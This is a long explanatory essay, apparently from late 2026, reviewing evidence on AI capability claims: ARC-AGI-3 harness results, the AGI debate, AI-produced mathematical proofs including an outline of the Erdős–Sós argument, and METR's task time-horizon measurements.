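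The 62.7% figure is the right one for comparing Astra with earlier models. Many news reports mistakenly compared its 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, and TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* admits that the site had done the same. The 99.9% figure seems fairer for a comparison with people, because the human players could remember their reasoning from one move to the next.

Some harnesses do more than preserve memory. ARC Prize asked researchers to build harnesses using three of the public games, then tested the harnesses on the rest. With one from Duke University, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a version of one game, but scored 0% on another game with or without the harness. ARC Prize keeps specially built harnesses off its official leaderboard because scores achieved with them partly reflect the intelligence of their designers.

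TNW reports that an Nvidia harness later let Claude Opus 5 finish every level, and Strands Agents, an open-source project, claims 99.95% for the same model with its own software. If these results hold up on games the designers had not studied, models could already learn such games in July, but the basic harness kept them from showing it.

### How well people do

ARC Prize says that humans can solve 100% of the games, while OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48%. Both can be true. ARC Prize accepted a game if at least two of the ten people who tried it finished every level. OpenAI's average, estimated from the records of play, includes people who gave up and people who took many more actions than necessary.

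In a hypothetical game with one level, five of ten people finish, taking 15, 18, 20, 30 and 40 actions. The median is 20. The three fastest players each score 100%, the most a finished game can earn, and the other two score 44% and 25%. The five who didn't finish score nothing. The average for all ten is 37%, even though people have shown they can solve the game.

OpenAI gave its 48% estimate alongside results for the public games, which are easier than the private ones. Astra's 62.7% on the private games, even with the restricted memory, is therefore probably better than an average person would do. With the Provider Adapter at maximum reasoning, Astra needed fewer actions than the median successful person on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average.

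Astra used a great deal of computation to achieve this. ARC Prize's 99.9% run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $340 a game, compared with about $13 for each game that a person attempted. Astra made fewer moves than people and did more computing between them. The old saying that computers make up for stupidity with speed would better describe a program that raced through thousands of moves until something worked.

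In its notes, Astra invented a compact shorthand for the objects in a game, the rules it had inferred and the steps it planned to take. In a separate test, ARC Prize let it write and run programs. In a maze game with guards, it wrote one program to find a route, added others for combat and moving patrols, and used another to check its predictions against what happened. Astra learned by experiment how unfamiliar games worked, which counts against Judea Pearl's criticism that deep learning is just curve fitting.

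The results also count against the claim that people learn more from less, at least if "less" means fewer moves in a new game. But the score doesn't account for what a player learned beforehand. People had years of experience and Astra had enormous amounts of training data, though outsiders can't check whether that data included practice on similar games. Chollet's formula would rate Astra lower for any relevant practice. Astra also learns a game without changing its weights, so it keeps the skill only as long as it has its notes and the record of its play.

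ARC Prize points out that the games are more orderly than life. In the games, the same action in the same situation always has the same result and every level has a definite goal, but a person starting a business or raising a child can't count on either.

### The right answer for the wrong reason

Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, thinks researchers still lack good ways to measure how machines think. In Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026), she describes AI as "alien intelligence". She recommends borrowing methods from psychologists who study babies and animals, since they can't simply ask their subjects what they know either. As a warning, she cites a horse that seemed to do arithmetic in the early 1900s.

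Clever Hans was a horse in Berlin that answered questions by tapping a hoof. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst found that Hans usually failed if the questioner didn't know the answer. People who did know it tensed slightly, without meaning to, as the count approached the right number and relaxed when it got there, and Hans had learned to watch for this. Asking him more sums would not have revealed this, because his method worked whenever someone present knew the answer.

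Mitchell and colleagues looked for the same kind of mistake in a 2025 study of grid puzzles like Chollet's, asking people and models for the rule they had used as well as the answer. With the grids written as text, the best models answered about as accurately as people, but more of their rules relied on accidental features, like "keep the higher number" in the invented puzzle. Given pictures of the grids, the models got far fewer answers right, although they often stated the intended rule and then failed to apply it. Judging the models by accuracy alone would therefore overestimate them on text grids and might underestimate them on pictures.

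An accidental rule is harder to sustain in ARC-AGI-3, because a player who has misunderstood the game usually finds out when a move does something unexpected. A single trick is unlikely to explain Astra's success on dozens of private games. Mitchell's criticism still applies to anyone who assumes that Astra must have the other abilities a person would need to play so well, as people once assumed about chess.

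### Has AGI arrived?

After Astra's release, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said that AGI had arrived. Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, wrote the same and added that 400,000 more of the chips his company sells were about to come online. Reports differ on whether OpenAI itself made the claim. TNW writes that the company "declared the AGI era", while Entrepreneur's *AI Benchmark Scores Don't Tell the Whole Story* says it stopped short of that.

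ARC Prize said it was not claiming that Astra was AGI, and Knoop wrote that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet". But ARC Prize's president, Greg Kamradt, called Astra "a meaningful step change" on OpenAI's launch page. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of deep learning, and Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, rejected the claim that AGI had arrived.

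Others thought human-level general intelligence had arrived long before Astra. In February 2026, the philosopher Eddy Keming Chen and three colleagues at the University of California, San Diego, argued in a comment in *Nature* that language models already had it. They pointed out that no person is an expert in everything, so it is unfair to require this of a machine. People judge one another's intelligence by what they say and do across many subjects, and Chen and colleagues thought current models passed by the same standard. They did not think general intelligence requires being infallible or thinking as humans do. They also argued that if a machine has an ability, it doesn't matter that the machine needed far more data than a person to learn it.

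One way to tell whether two people disagree about facts is to ask whether they would predict different results for the same test. Chen and Chollet could agree on every score a model has achieved and still reach different verdicts, because only Chollet's definition depends on how efficiently the model learned.

The people George Musser interviewed for *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* also disagree largely about what the word means. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, treats generality and ability as separate. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, whereas the first large language models were clumsy but could attempt almost anything, so he thinks they were already AGI. Joscha Bach, another AI researcher, says a truly intelligent system should not have to take in the whole internet. Both men presumably know how much text the models needed and how many subjects they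 can discuss.

Ben Goertzel, who helped to popularise the term AGI, told Musser that Astra only does things he could do himself, but faster. This is close to the old saying, though it doesn't call the computer stupid. Goertzel also thinks that Astra lacks a creative spark. That may be partly a disagreement about facts, because if a model kept producing important ideas that experts had missed, he would have to explain where they came from.

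Another factual disagreement is whether Astra's skill at learning games carries over to less orderly problems. TNW reports that when Astra came out, it scored 61 on a broad index of abilities compiled by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, the same as the model it replaced. It had improved on some parts and got worse on others. The firm introduced a harder version of the index the next day, so the unchanged score may partly reflect weaknesses in the old tests, but Astra's large gain on ARC-AGI-3 didn't bring equal gains everywhere.

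Another issue is how reliable the models are on easy tasks. Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, uses the phrase "jagged AGI" for systems that are superhuman at some things and unreliable at others. People can agree on how many errors a system makes and still disagree about how many a generally intelligent system may make.

In his 2024 analysis of o3, Chollet offered a standard for AGI that doesn't require calculating his formula. He wrote that AGI will be here when it becomes impossible to create tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI. ARC Prize is now considering how to test open-ended invention and AI self-improvement, neither of which is easy for ordinary people.

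A test that Google introduced in November 2026 is closer to Chollet's standard. Google's *We’re launching Humanity’s First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* describes 544 elementary questions in words and pictures. One shows a neon sign and asks for the colour of the third letter in each word. Models have to answer the questions and slight variations of them correctly every time. Google says that leading models improved significantly over the previous six months, but it has opened a three-week competition, ending on 15 December, for everyday questions that they still get wrong. AGI has not arrived by Chollet's standard as long as people can easily come up with such questions.

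## Research mathematics: the strongest case against the saying

AI models that still get some everyday questions wrong have solved problems that professional mathematicians had failed to solve for decades. Herbert Simon expected a computer to discover an important theorem by 1967. It took until 2026, but then it happened several times. At least one of the proofs is simple enough to outline here.

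### Why mathematics suits current training

Reinforcement learning depends on a reliable reward. If a model finds a correct proof once in 1,000 attempts, a grader who wrongly accepts 1% of bad proofs will reward about ten bad proofs along with the correct one, so training will mostly teach the model to write convincing mistakes. Mathematics and programming allow unusually reliable checks because a computer can compare an answer with a known one, run a program or verify a proof.

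A reliable check also helps after training. A model that succeeds once in 1,000 attempts has a 95% chance of at least one success in 3,000, and the checker will find it, so nobody has to read all 3,000.

Long proofs in ordinary language are harder to grade. In June 2025 the mathematician Terence Tao thought problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, were too hard for AI to solve under contest conditions. "You can't hire enough humans to grade those," he said of the proofs a model would need for training. The Decoder's *OpenAI’s math gold hints that AI may soon tackle even longer* reports that an experimental OpenAI model later solved five of the six problems in that year's contest, writing its proofs in plain language without tools. Three former medallists graded them. OpenAI credited general advances in reinforcement learning but did not explain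 how it had got round the grading problem.

### What a computer-checked proof guarantees

Lean is a programming language for writing proofs in enough detail that a computer can check every step. A small program called the kernel accepts a step only if it follows by fixed rules from the axioms, the definitions and earlier steps, so a wrong argument fails even if it is persuasive.

A Lean proof guarantees only that the statement written in Lean is true, and that may not be the question people meant to ask. For example, Lean's natural numbers don't include negative numbers, so 3 − 5 comes out as 0, and a careless translation can turn a hard conjecture into an easy one. The original question may also be vague. Adamczewski and Bloom, in *FrontierMath Erdős*, describe a program that searched for Lean proofs of 353 statements based on questions by Paul Erdős. One question used the word "density",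 which has several technical meanings. The program disproved the conjecture under one meaning and proved it under another. The conjecture remains open under a third.

A model might also redefine a term so that the conjecture becomes trivial, or leave a placeholder where a difficult step should be. A program called Comparator, from the organisation that develops Lean, rejects proofs that do either. People still have to judge whether a result is new and whether it matters.

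Writing a proof in Lean can be much more work than writing it for people. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture in 18 pages. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that the Lean version took 1.2 million lines, mainly because the proof relied on a deep theorem that nobody had yet added to Lean's library.

### From 5% to 97.6% on FrontierMath

High-school mathematics was still a challenge for AI as recently as mid-2024, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath*. The institute's main mathematics test, also called FrontierMath, consists of original problems. According to the website systems-analysis.ru, most have a final answer that a computer can check but need substantial theory to solve.

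When Epoch AI launched Tier 4, the hardest level, in July 2025, the best model scored about 5% on its 50 problems. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), and then solved the last problem no AI had solved.

The two scores are not strictly comparable, because Epoch AI found errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems and replaced the Tier 4 set in June 2026 with a corrected one of 43 problems. The early scores may have been too low, since a model gets no credit for a correct answer when the answer key is wrong. But even if 42% of the original Tier 4 problems had been impossible to get right, a perfect model would have scored 58%, so errors can't explain most of the rise.

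Epoch AI also discloses that OpenAI paid to have the original problems created. The problems already have solutions, so a high score doesn't show that a model can discover anything new.

### Sixty-eight open problems

Testing models on unsolved problems avoids that objection, provided the problems are in fact unsolved. In October 2025 an OpenAI vice president claimed that GPT-5 had solved ten open Erdős problems. SiliconANGLE (2026) recounts that GPT-5 had actually found published solutions unknown to Thomas Bloom, the mathematician who runs the website cataloguing the problems. Bloom called the claim "a dramatic misrepresentation".

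Bloom later worked with Tom Adamczewski of Epoch AI on a fairer test. From the 652 problems still open on his site, he chose the 68 conjectures he considered most interesting and difficult. A person who settled any of them could expect to publish the solution in a leading journal. Each model got one attempt per conjecture, limited to $300 and 72 hours, and had to prove or disprove it in Lean. The models had no internet access or human help but could consult an offline library of 476,000 papers.

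GPT-6 Astra settled two of the 68. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 settled none. Epoch AI then gave Astra more attempts, with larger budgets and varied software, and its total rose to five.

| Subject of the conjecture | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sets of numbers with distinct sums | disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| Colouring infinite networks | disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
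| Prime factors of sums | proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| Trees in networks (Erdős–Sós) | proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| Networks that avoid a pattern | proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |

The costs in the table exclude failed attempts. Astra failed in all 172 completed attempts at 56 other conjectures. Epoch AI spent over $220,000 in all, or about $44,000 for each conjecture settled. The original benchmark run cost about $20,000, or about $10,000 for each conjecture settled.

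Erdős's conjecture about distinct sums dates from 1931, and he called it "perhaps my first serious problem". It concerns sets of whole numbers in which no two different selections have the same total. The powers of two 1, 2, 4 and 8 form such a set, but so do 3, 5, 6 and 7, which have a smaller largest number. Erdős believed that the largest of *n* such numbers is always at least some fixed fraction of 2^n. The best construction before 2026 reduced the fraction to about 22%. Astra disproved the conjecture by showing that the fraction can be as small as one likes for large enough sets.

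### How Astra proved the Erdős–Sós conjecture

The conjecture that Erdős and Vera Sós made in 1962 is about networks, such as a group of people and the friendships among them. A tree is a connected pattern with no loops, such as a chain of four people or one person with three friends. They conjectured that if people have more than *k* − 2 friends on average, the network must contain every tree of *k* people.

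For trees of four people, the average has to be above 2, because in a network of separate trios of friends, everyone has exactly two friends but no four people are connected.

A weaker result that requires twice as many friendships is easy to prove. Mathematicians took more than 60 years to remove that factor of two, although they managed it for many special kinds of tree before then. According to *Erdős-Sós via random cyclic orderings* (2026), a well-known team announced an elaborate proof for sufficiently large trees in 2015 but never shared it publicly.

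Astra's proof, which Adamczewski and Bloom outline, counts the same thing in two ways:

1. Line the people up in every possible order. There are n! orders, meaning n × (n − 1) × … × 1.
2. In each line, mark every friend of the person at the front. Each person is at the front of (n − 1)! lines, and everyone's numbers of friends add up to 2m, because each friendship involves two people. The total number of marks is therefore 2m × (n − 1)!.
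3. Call a mark good if the people from the front of the line up to that mark contain the tree, with the front person in a chosen position in it. Prove that the marks that aren't good number at most (k − 2) × n! in total.
4. If the network doesn't contain the tree, no mark is good, so 2m × (n − 1)! is at most (k − 2) × n!. Dividing both by n! shows that 2m/n is at most k − 2. But 2m/n is the average number of friends, so any network with a higher average must contain the tree.

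The third step is the difficult one, though it is easy when the tree is one person with k − 1 friends and that person is at the front. The first k − 2 marks in a line are bad because too few friends have appeared, and every later mark is good, so no line has more than k − 2 bad marks. Astra proved the same total for all trees by induction, using the result for smaller trees to prove it for larger ones.

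People supplied the conjecture, its translation into Lean, the tools and the library, but not this argument. Counting something two ways is an old technique, and Astra presumably learned it from human mathematics, but specialists had not found this use of it. *A short proof of the Erdős–Sós Conjecture* (2026) calls the argument "very ingenious and surprising" and gives a simpler version.

Other mathematicians have built on it. *Are trees really just butterflies in disguise?* (2026), a paper on a more general conjecture, was being proofread when its authors heard the news. They found that Astra's method proved their whole conjecture, and wrote out the adaptation without using AI. *The Erdős-Sós conjecture in dense graphs* (2026) gives a partial result reached by hand, and a version was ready in June. The paper describes the result as "now eclipsed by the AI proof", but says its methods are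 expected to remain useful.

### The Navier–Stokes claim

OpenAI has made larger claims that are harder to judge. On 1 August 2026 it announced ten results from Astra, including the first improvement since 1978 to a limit on how tightly spheres can pack in many dimensions. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* says that Astra generated the mathematical arguments and people helped with the manuscripts and Lean proofs. eWeek's *OpenAI’s New Astra Model Made 10 Math Advances* reports that the successful solutions would have cost about $2,000 at an earlier model's prices. That figure leaves out any failed attempts.

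On 8 September OpenAI claimed to have solved one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each of which carries a $1 million prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute. The problem concerns the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. Mathematicians wanted to know whether a smooth three-dimensional flow could speed up without limit in a finite time, at which point the equations would stop describing a real fluid. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents a proof that it can. In the flow it describes, a whirlpool spirals inwards and stretches, spinning ever faster as it narrows, while its total energy stays finite.

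In the proof, a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. The official problem allows this, so the proof, if correct, would resolve the problem. But it would not show whether a fluid could break down in the same way without an outside force.

An unreleased model, which OpenAI calls significantly more capable than Astra, produced the proof. The successful group had about 10,000 copies of the model working at once as agents, and they finished about 88 hours after the first agents started. They wrote roughly 130 billion tokens, which would take a person over 700 years to read nonstop at 250 words a minute. Astra then spent 17 hours translating the proof into Lean.

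OpenAI's staff steered this effort. They assigned different versions of the problem to different groups of agents. After one group solved a related problem about fluids without viscosity, the staff moved more agents to Navier–Stokes and gave them that solution. They also used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to collect each group's most useful ideas and pass them on. The Erdős–Sós proof is therefore better evidence of what a model can do without guidance.

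The proof's origins were also disputed. OpenAI started on the problem after hearing a rumour about work by Levent Alpöge of Anthropic and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University, who turned out to have solved a different problem about fluids. OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work before it was released. It says it can't rule out that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models, but thinks this unlikely.

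Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* treated the problem as solved. International Business Times' *OpenAI Says AI Agents Solved $1M Navier-Stokes Math Problem In 88 Hours* noted that nobody outside OpenAI had verified the proof and that the Clay Institute had not accepted it.

### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an unreleased model. They form 372 families of related results, since some manuscripts prove another's result a second way or derive a consequence from it. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems. If each family settled one problem, the model succeeded on roughly 9%.

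The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model*, citing *Scientific American*, says that this time a single agent, rather than a swarm, produced nearly all the results from a single prompt. OpenAI says the results took an average of about three hours' worth of ChatGPT Pro's computation. The exceptions to the standard procedure include some of the most famous results, such as one about the Riemann zeta function, which is closely connected to the distribution of prime numbers.

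The collection also includes a claimed proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central question about which problems computers can solve even approximately. According to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, mathematicians had not confirmed the best-known claims when the papers came out, and OpenAI had not published its prompts.

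A day later OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error in a proof. It revised 14 others to repair proofs or clarify conditions. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results had a Lean version.

All 68 of Bloom's conjectures were open in August. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) lists 17 of them as solved by 29 October, many by the new proofs in OpenAI's release.

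The evidence is much stronger for some of these results than for others:

| Result | Checked in Lean | Confirmation by outside mathematicians |
|---|---|---|
| Unit distance conjecture (May) | yes | Bloom helped to verify the paper |
| Ten results (August) | yes | no peer review when announced; Bloom called them "big news" |
| Erdős–Sós conjecture | yes | several groups have simplified or extended the proof |
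| Astra's four other Erdős solutions | yes | Bloom has written informal explanations, but experts have yet to study the proofs fully |
| Navier–Stokes | yes, by OpenAI | none reported when announced |
| October manuscripts | about 42% of main results | none for the best-known claims when published |

An independent group of mathematicians advised OpenAI on how to release the October results but did not endorse them. Exame's *OpenAI divulga 722 manuscritos matemáticos criados por IA ainda não lançada* (2026) reports that the group wants AI companies to stop trying advanced problems on models that other researchers can't use.

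### What is left of "only following instructions"

According to the strict 1964 version of the instruction claim, people had to tell a computer both what to do and how to do it. People still told Astra what to do, but nobody told it how to prove the Erdős–Sós conjecture, because nobody knew how. Like AlphaGo Zero, Astra went beyond what its makers understood, contrary to Arthur Samuel's view.

A sceptic might answer that Astra won by brute force. The sums involved don't support this for the Erdős problems. If a proof is 1,000 symbols long and each symbol could be any of 50, there are 50^1000 possible texts, so a machine that tried them blindly would never finish. It needs good judgement about what to try. GPT-5.6 Sol costs about half as much per token as Astra, so it could write roughly twice as much for its $300, and it solved nothing. (Astra may do more calculation for each token, so this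 doesn't prove that Sol had more computing power.)

Computing power also mattered because it helped produce a better model. Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz, says the groundbreaking results began once the company moved to a model with a log-perplexity of about 0.76. The Navier–Stokes proof took an enormous amount of computation, reportedly costing millions of dollars, but most of the October results took far less.

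The objection that people chose the problems is stronger. Adamczewski and Bloom say their benchmark doesn't test the ability to find good questions, which is the harder part of much research. They quote the mathematician Daniel Litt, who finds that discovering the right intermediate statements is often much harder than proving them. Astra must find some of these statements itself in any long proof, but it has not had to decide which questions are worth years of work.

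Choosing the question can even be the main obstacle. One of the ten August results was the existence of a non-sofic group, an algebraic object mathematicians had long sought. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* reports that people then got GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable to prove the same thing in ordinary chat windows. Those models were already available, but apparently nobody had asked them in the right way. Knowing that a solution existed may also have helped people keep trying.

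Even so, a graduate student who solves a famous problem chosen by a supervisor gets credit for solving it. Astra has not done everything a mathematician does, but that doesn't make the proof any less of an achievement.

The sceptics' best reply is that models have succeeded where answers are easy to check. Models don't always need Lean to succeed, though. In the second round of First Proof, a test of research problems whose solutions had never been published, thirty experts graded proofs written in ordinary language. At least one of four AI systems got a passing grade on 7 of the 10 problems. But each of the 39 submissions needed two or three referees, and the organisers would have to repeat that work for every new system, which is far too slow for training a model on millions of attempts.

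Outside mathematics and programming, even experts may be unable to tell whether an answer is right when they see it. A company that changes its prices may wait a year for the result, and then not know how much of it the new prices caused. Skill at proving theorems could still carry over to such work, as general reasoning skills sometimes do in people. But models can't practise such work the way they practise proofs, so there is less reason to expect them to improve at it as quickly.

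## Long tasks in offices and laboratories

Work that nobody can check quickly is common in offices and laboratories, and much of it takes days. Researchers know more about how AI systems handle long tasks than about how they handle tasks that are hard to check, because length is easier to measure. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, estimates each system's time horizon, which is the length of task the system can complete at a stated success rate. Task length here means how long the task takes a skilled person.

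### From human times to a success curve

METR first pays people to do a set of tasks, mostly involving software. The programming blog emptysqua.re explains that participants earned extra for speed or success, and that they failed if they gave up, submitted a wrong answer or ran out of time after eight hours. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times as the task's length, so a task that three people finish in 2, 4 and 8 hours counts as a four-hour task. AI systems then attempt the same tasks. The length refers only to human working time, and a machine may finish a four-hour task in minutes.

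For each system, METR then fits a curve that relates the chance of success to the length of the task. It can be written as

probability of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^k)

where t is the task's length, h is the 50% time horizon and k sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the probability is one half. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* explains that the 80% horizon comes from the same curve, read at a different height.

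The two horizons can be far apart. For Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, METR's estimates are about 12 hours at 50% and only 1 hour 10 minutes at 80%. Those two points make k about 0.6, which gives the rest of the curve:

| Time the task takes a person | Chance that Opus 4.6 succeeds |
|---|---|
| 18 minutes | 90% |
| 1 hour 10 minutes | 80% |
| 3 hours | 70% |
| 12 hours | 50% |
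| 40 hours | 33% |

An employer who could tolerate only one failure in 100 would have to limit the model to tasks of about 20 seconds. The curve is unreliable at such high success rates, though, because a few faulty test questions could cause that many failures. The model may also reach its 50% success rate on 12-hour tasks by nearly always completing half of them and never completing the others, rather than by having an even chance at each.

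### Thirty seconds to a working week

The 50% horizon has grown enormously since the first version of ChatGPT. The figures up to Opus 4.6 come from Timothy B. Lee's *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026).

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
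| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |

In May 2026 METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, with a time horizon of 16 hours or more. It also warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the existing tasks. METR needs tasks a model can't do to find where the model's success falls to 50%, and METR was running out of them. Of the 228 tasks in the set that METR (2026) introduced in January, only 31 took people eight hours or more. The uncertainty was already large for Opus 4.6, whose true horizon could have been anywhere from 5 to 66 hours.

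METR published a harder set of tasks in November, described in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon is doubling every 3.6 months. At that rate, February's twelve-hour horizon would have grown to about 46 hours by Astra's release in September, which agrees with the figure of a working week. But most of the human times in the new set are estimates, because few experts will spend weeks on a test task to be timed.

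Errors in the human times affect the horizons much more than the trend. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's earlier data and found that a systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people would multiply or divide the horizons by 2.3. Counting the people who failed, whom METR leaves out of its averages, would raise the horizons by 28% to 47%. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. If every task takes people twice as long as METR estimates, every model's horizon doubles and the growth rate stays the same. The trend could still be distorted if METR gave its hardest tasks to its most skilled people, because those tasks would look shorter than they are for a typical programmer.

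### Sixteen minutes at OpenAI

AI companies have begun to publish how often their models succeed at tasks that their own staff assign, and the horizons in these figures are much shorter. In September 2026, OpenAI published success rates for tasks of different lengths, covering January to July, and in November it published a revised and longer series. Google published a similar chart with its Gemini 4 Argon model. In a November essay, *The Real World vs the Graphs*, the author and investor Ramez Naam used both companies' data to work out how long a task could be before success fell below 80%. He got about 9 minutes for Google and 16 for OpenAI. The OpenAI figure was adjusted upward because some failures came from ambiguous or impossible requests and from faulty tools.

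Naam compared these figures with what METR's test would suggest. He based his estimates on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many benchmarks, and a rule of thumb that the 80% horizon doubles with every five points on the index. This gave roughly nine hours for OpenAI, 33 times its real-world figure, and roughly six hours for Google, 41 times its figure. He also found that OpenAI's real-world horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than projected.

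According to Faisal, OpenAI acknowledged in a November post that its models do worse on employees' tasks than on the easier, checkable ones in METR's original set. Help Net Security reports that in OpenAI's September figures, a person had to step in on over half of the successful agent tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range.

The size of the gap is more doubtful. METR's times come from generally skilled programmers who are new to a problem, and Naam acknowledges that an expert in the field may be as much as ten times faster. If the companies' task lengths reflect experts working on familiar code, this difference could reduce the gap from a factor of 33 to as little as about three.

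The gap also sounds larger than it is because success rates fall slowly as tasks get longer. On a success curve like that of Opus 4.6, a 33-fold difference in the 80% horizon is equivalent to a fall in the success rate from 80% to 33% on the same tasks. That is a serious drop, but it doesn't mean the model is 33 times less capable.

The slow growth at OpenAI might also be due to people's tendency to give an assistant harder requests once they find it can handle easy ones. Its success rate can then stay flat while it improves. Naam's adjustment for impossible requests wouldn't remove this effect, because the harder requests are possible. Finally, his comparison relies on a rule of thumb fitted to earlier models. If the rule puts a model ten points too high on the index, the model's estimated horizon is four times too long.

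These objections could shrink the gap a great deal, but they would all have to be near their strongest to close it. Naam seems right to draw the more modest conclusion that a horizon of a working week does not mean a company can hand an AI system an ordinary week's work.

### What the benchmark leaves out

An invented example shows what the benchmark misses. In a test task, a model might have to change a program so that it passes twelve checks. In an office, a manager might say that customers find the monthly report confusing and ask an employee to fix it. The employee first has to find out which customers are confused, what confuses them, and whether another department relies on the part they dislike. Some of this information is in old emails, and some of it only a colleague on holiday knows. Two competent people might also disagree about whether the new report is better.

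Lee points out that workplace tasks are connected to other tasks and to other people, that the goal may change along the way, and that sometimes it isn't clear what needs doing. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, quotes METR's own list of how its original tasks differed from real ones. A computer could score all of them, none involved working with or against other agents, and mistakes had consequences in very few. In an office, an agent that emails the wrong file to a client can't just try again.

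Witkin goes too far in concluding that the benchmark gives us almost no information about whether AI will soon replace knowledge workers. A model that couldn't complete long, tidy software tasks would hardly manage long, untidy ones, so the horizon is evidence of what models can't yet do, though it is weaker evidence of what they can.

Work that passes every check can still be poor. Second Thoughts' *35 Thoughts About AGI and 1 About GPT-5*, a 2025 essay by a software developer, points out that code may produce the right output and still be needlessly long or repeat something elsewhere in the program. A benchmark marks such code correct, but the problems appear months later, when somebody has to maintain a program full of it.

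### Tests of judgement

METR's November update includes some tasks that require judgement. In one, models designed AI evaluations for METR's research, and METR's staff rated the designs. Every model had been "clearly below the bar" a year earlier, but Claude Opus 5.5 was now "borderline above the bar". Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the staff still did not consider any of the AI-designed evaluations useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. METR has only a few tasks like these, so it can't yet say how fast models are improving at them.

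Another METR experiment used cost to measure judgement. It was based on the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest in which volunteers try to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Since May 2024, 82 improvements have cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports METR's estimate that each 1% gain took a person about 16 hours, or roughly $2,500 of labour, most of it spent on ideas that failed. METR then gave six AI models up to $10,000 each to improve on a record from March 2026. GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 made no real progress, while GPT-5.5 gained about 1% and Opus 4.8 about 1.5%.

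The speedrun's maintainer thought about 70% of the AI-generated ideas were usable, though many weren't very original. The models also started from a program that people had already improved dozens of times, which left few easy gains. Results are easy to check here, so the difficulty is probably in deciding which ideas deserve an expensive trial.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Peter Kirgis and colleagues tested agents on complete research projects. They gave agents running on Opus 4.8 the questions behind two unpublished papers for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected the research in both cases. A repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol had much the same result. Two case studies can't establish a success rate, and authors may be hard on work that departs from their own. Still,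 the old saying would not have led anyone to expect agents that can write and run experiments unaided but fall short in drawing conclusions from them.

The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI systems succeed at paid work outside research. The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI collected 240 paid projects that freelancers had completed, including architectural drawings, product animations, games and data analysis. Half had taken the freelancer more than about 11 hours. Evaluators compared each AI system's files with the freelancer's and judged whether a reasonable client would accept the AI system's work. When the index came out in October 2025, the best system, an agent called Manus, succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. Nearly half of the failures involved poor quality, and more than a third involved incomplete work, such as a video that stopped after a few seconds.

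That score is for 2025 systems, so it doesn't show how well Astra or Opus 5.5 would do. The index also requires much more than reasoning, since an agent has to operate design software and notice that a chair in its drawing has three legs. GPT-5 completed fewer than 2% of the projects, even though METR estimated its horizon at three hours. A high score on long software tasks gave clients very little evidence of whether the model could do these jobs.

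### Anthropic's researchers and their assistants

A system can be useful long before it can finish a project alone. The best evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which estimates that Anthropic's models are now improving about twice as fast as before. METR's staff spent eleven weeks on it, with access to internal data and about fifteen interviews.

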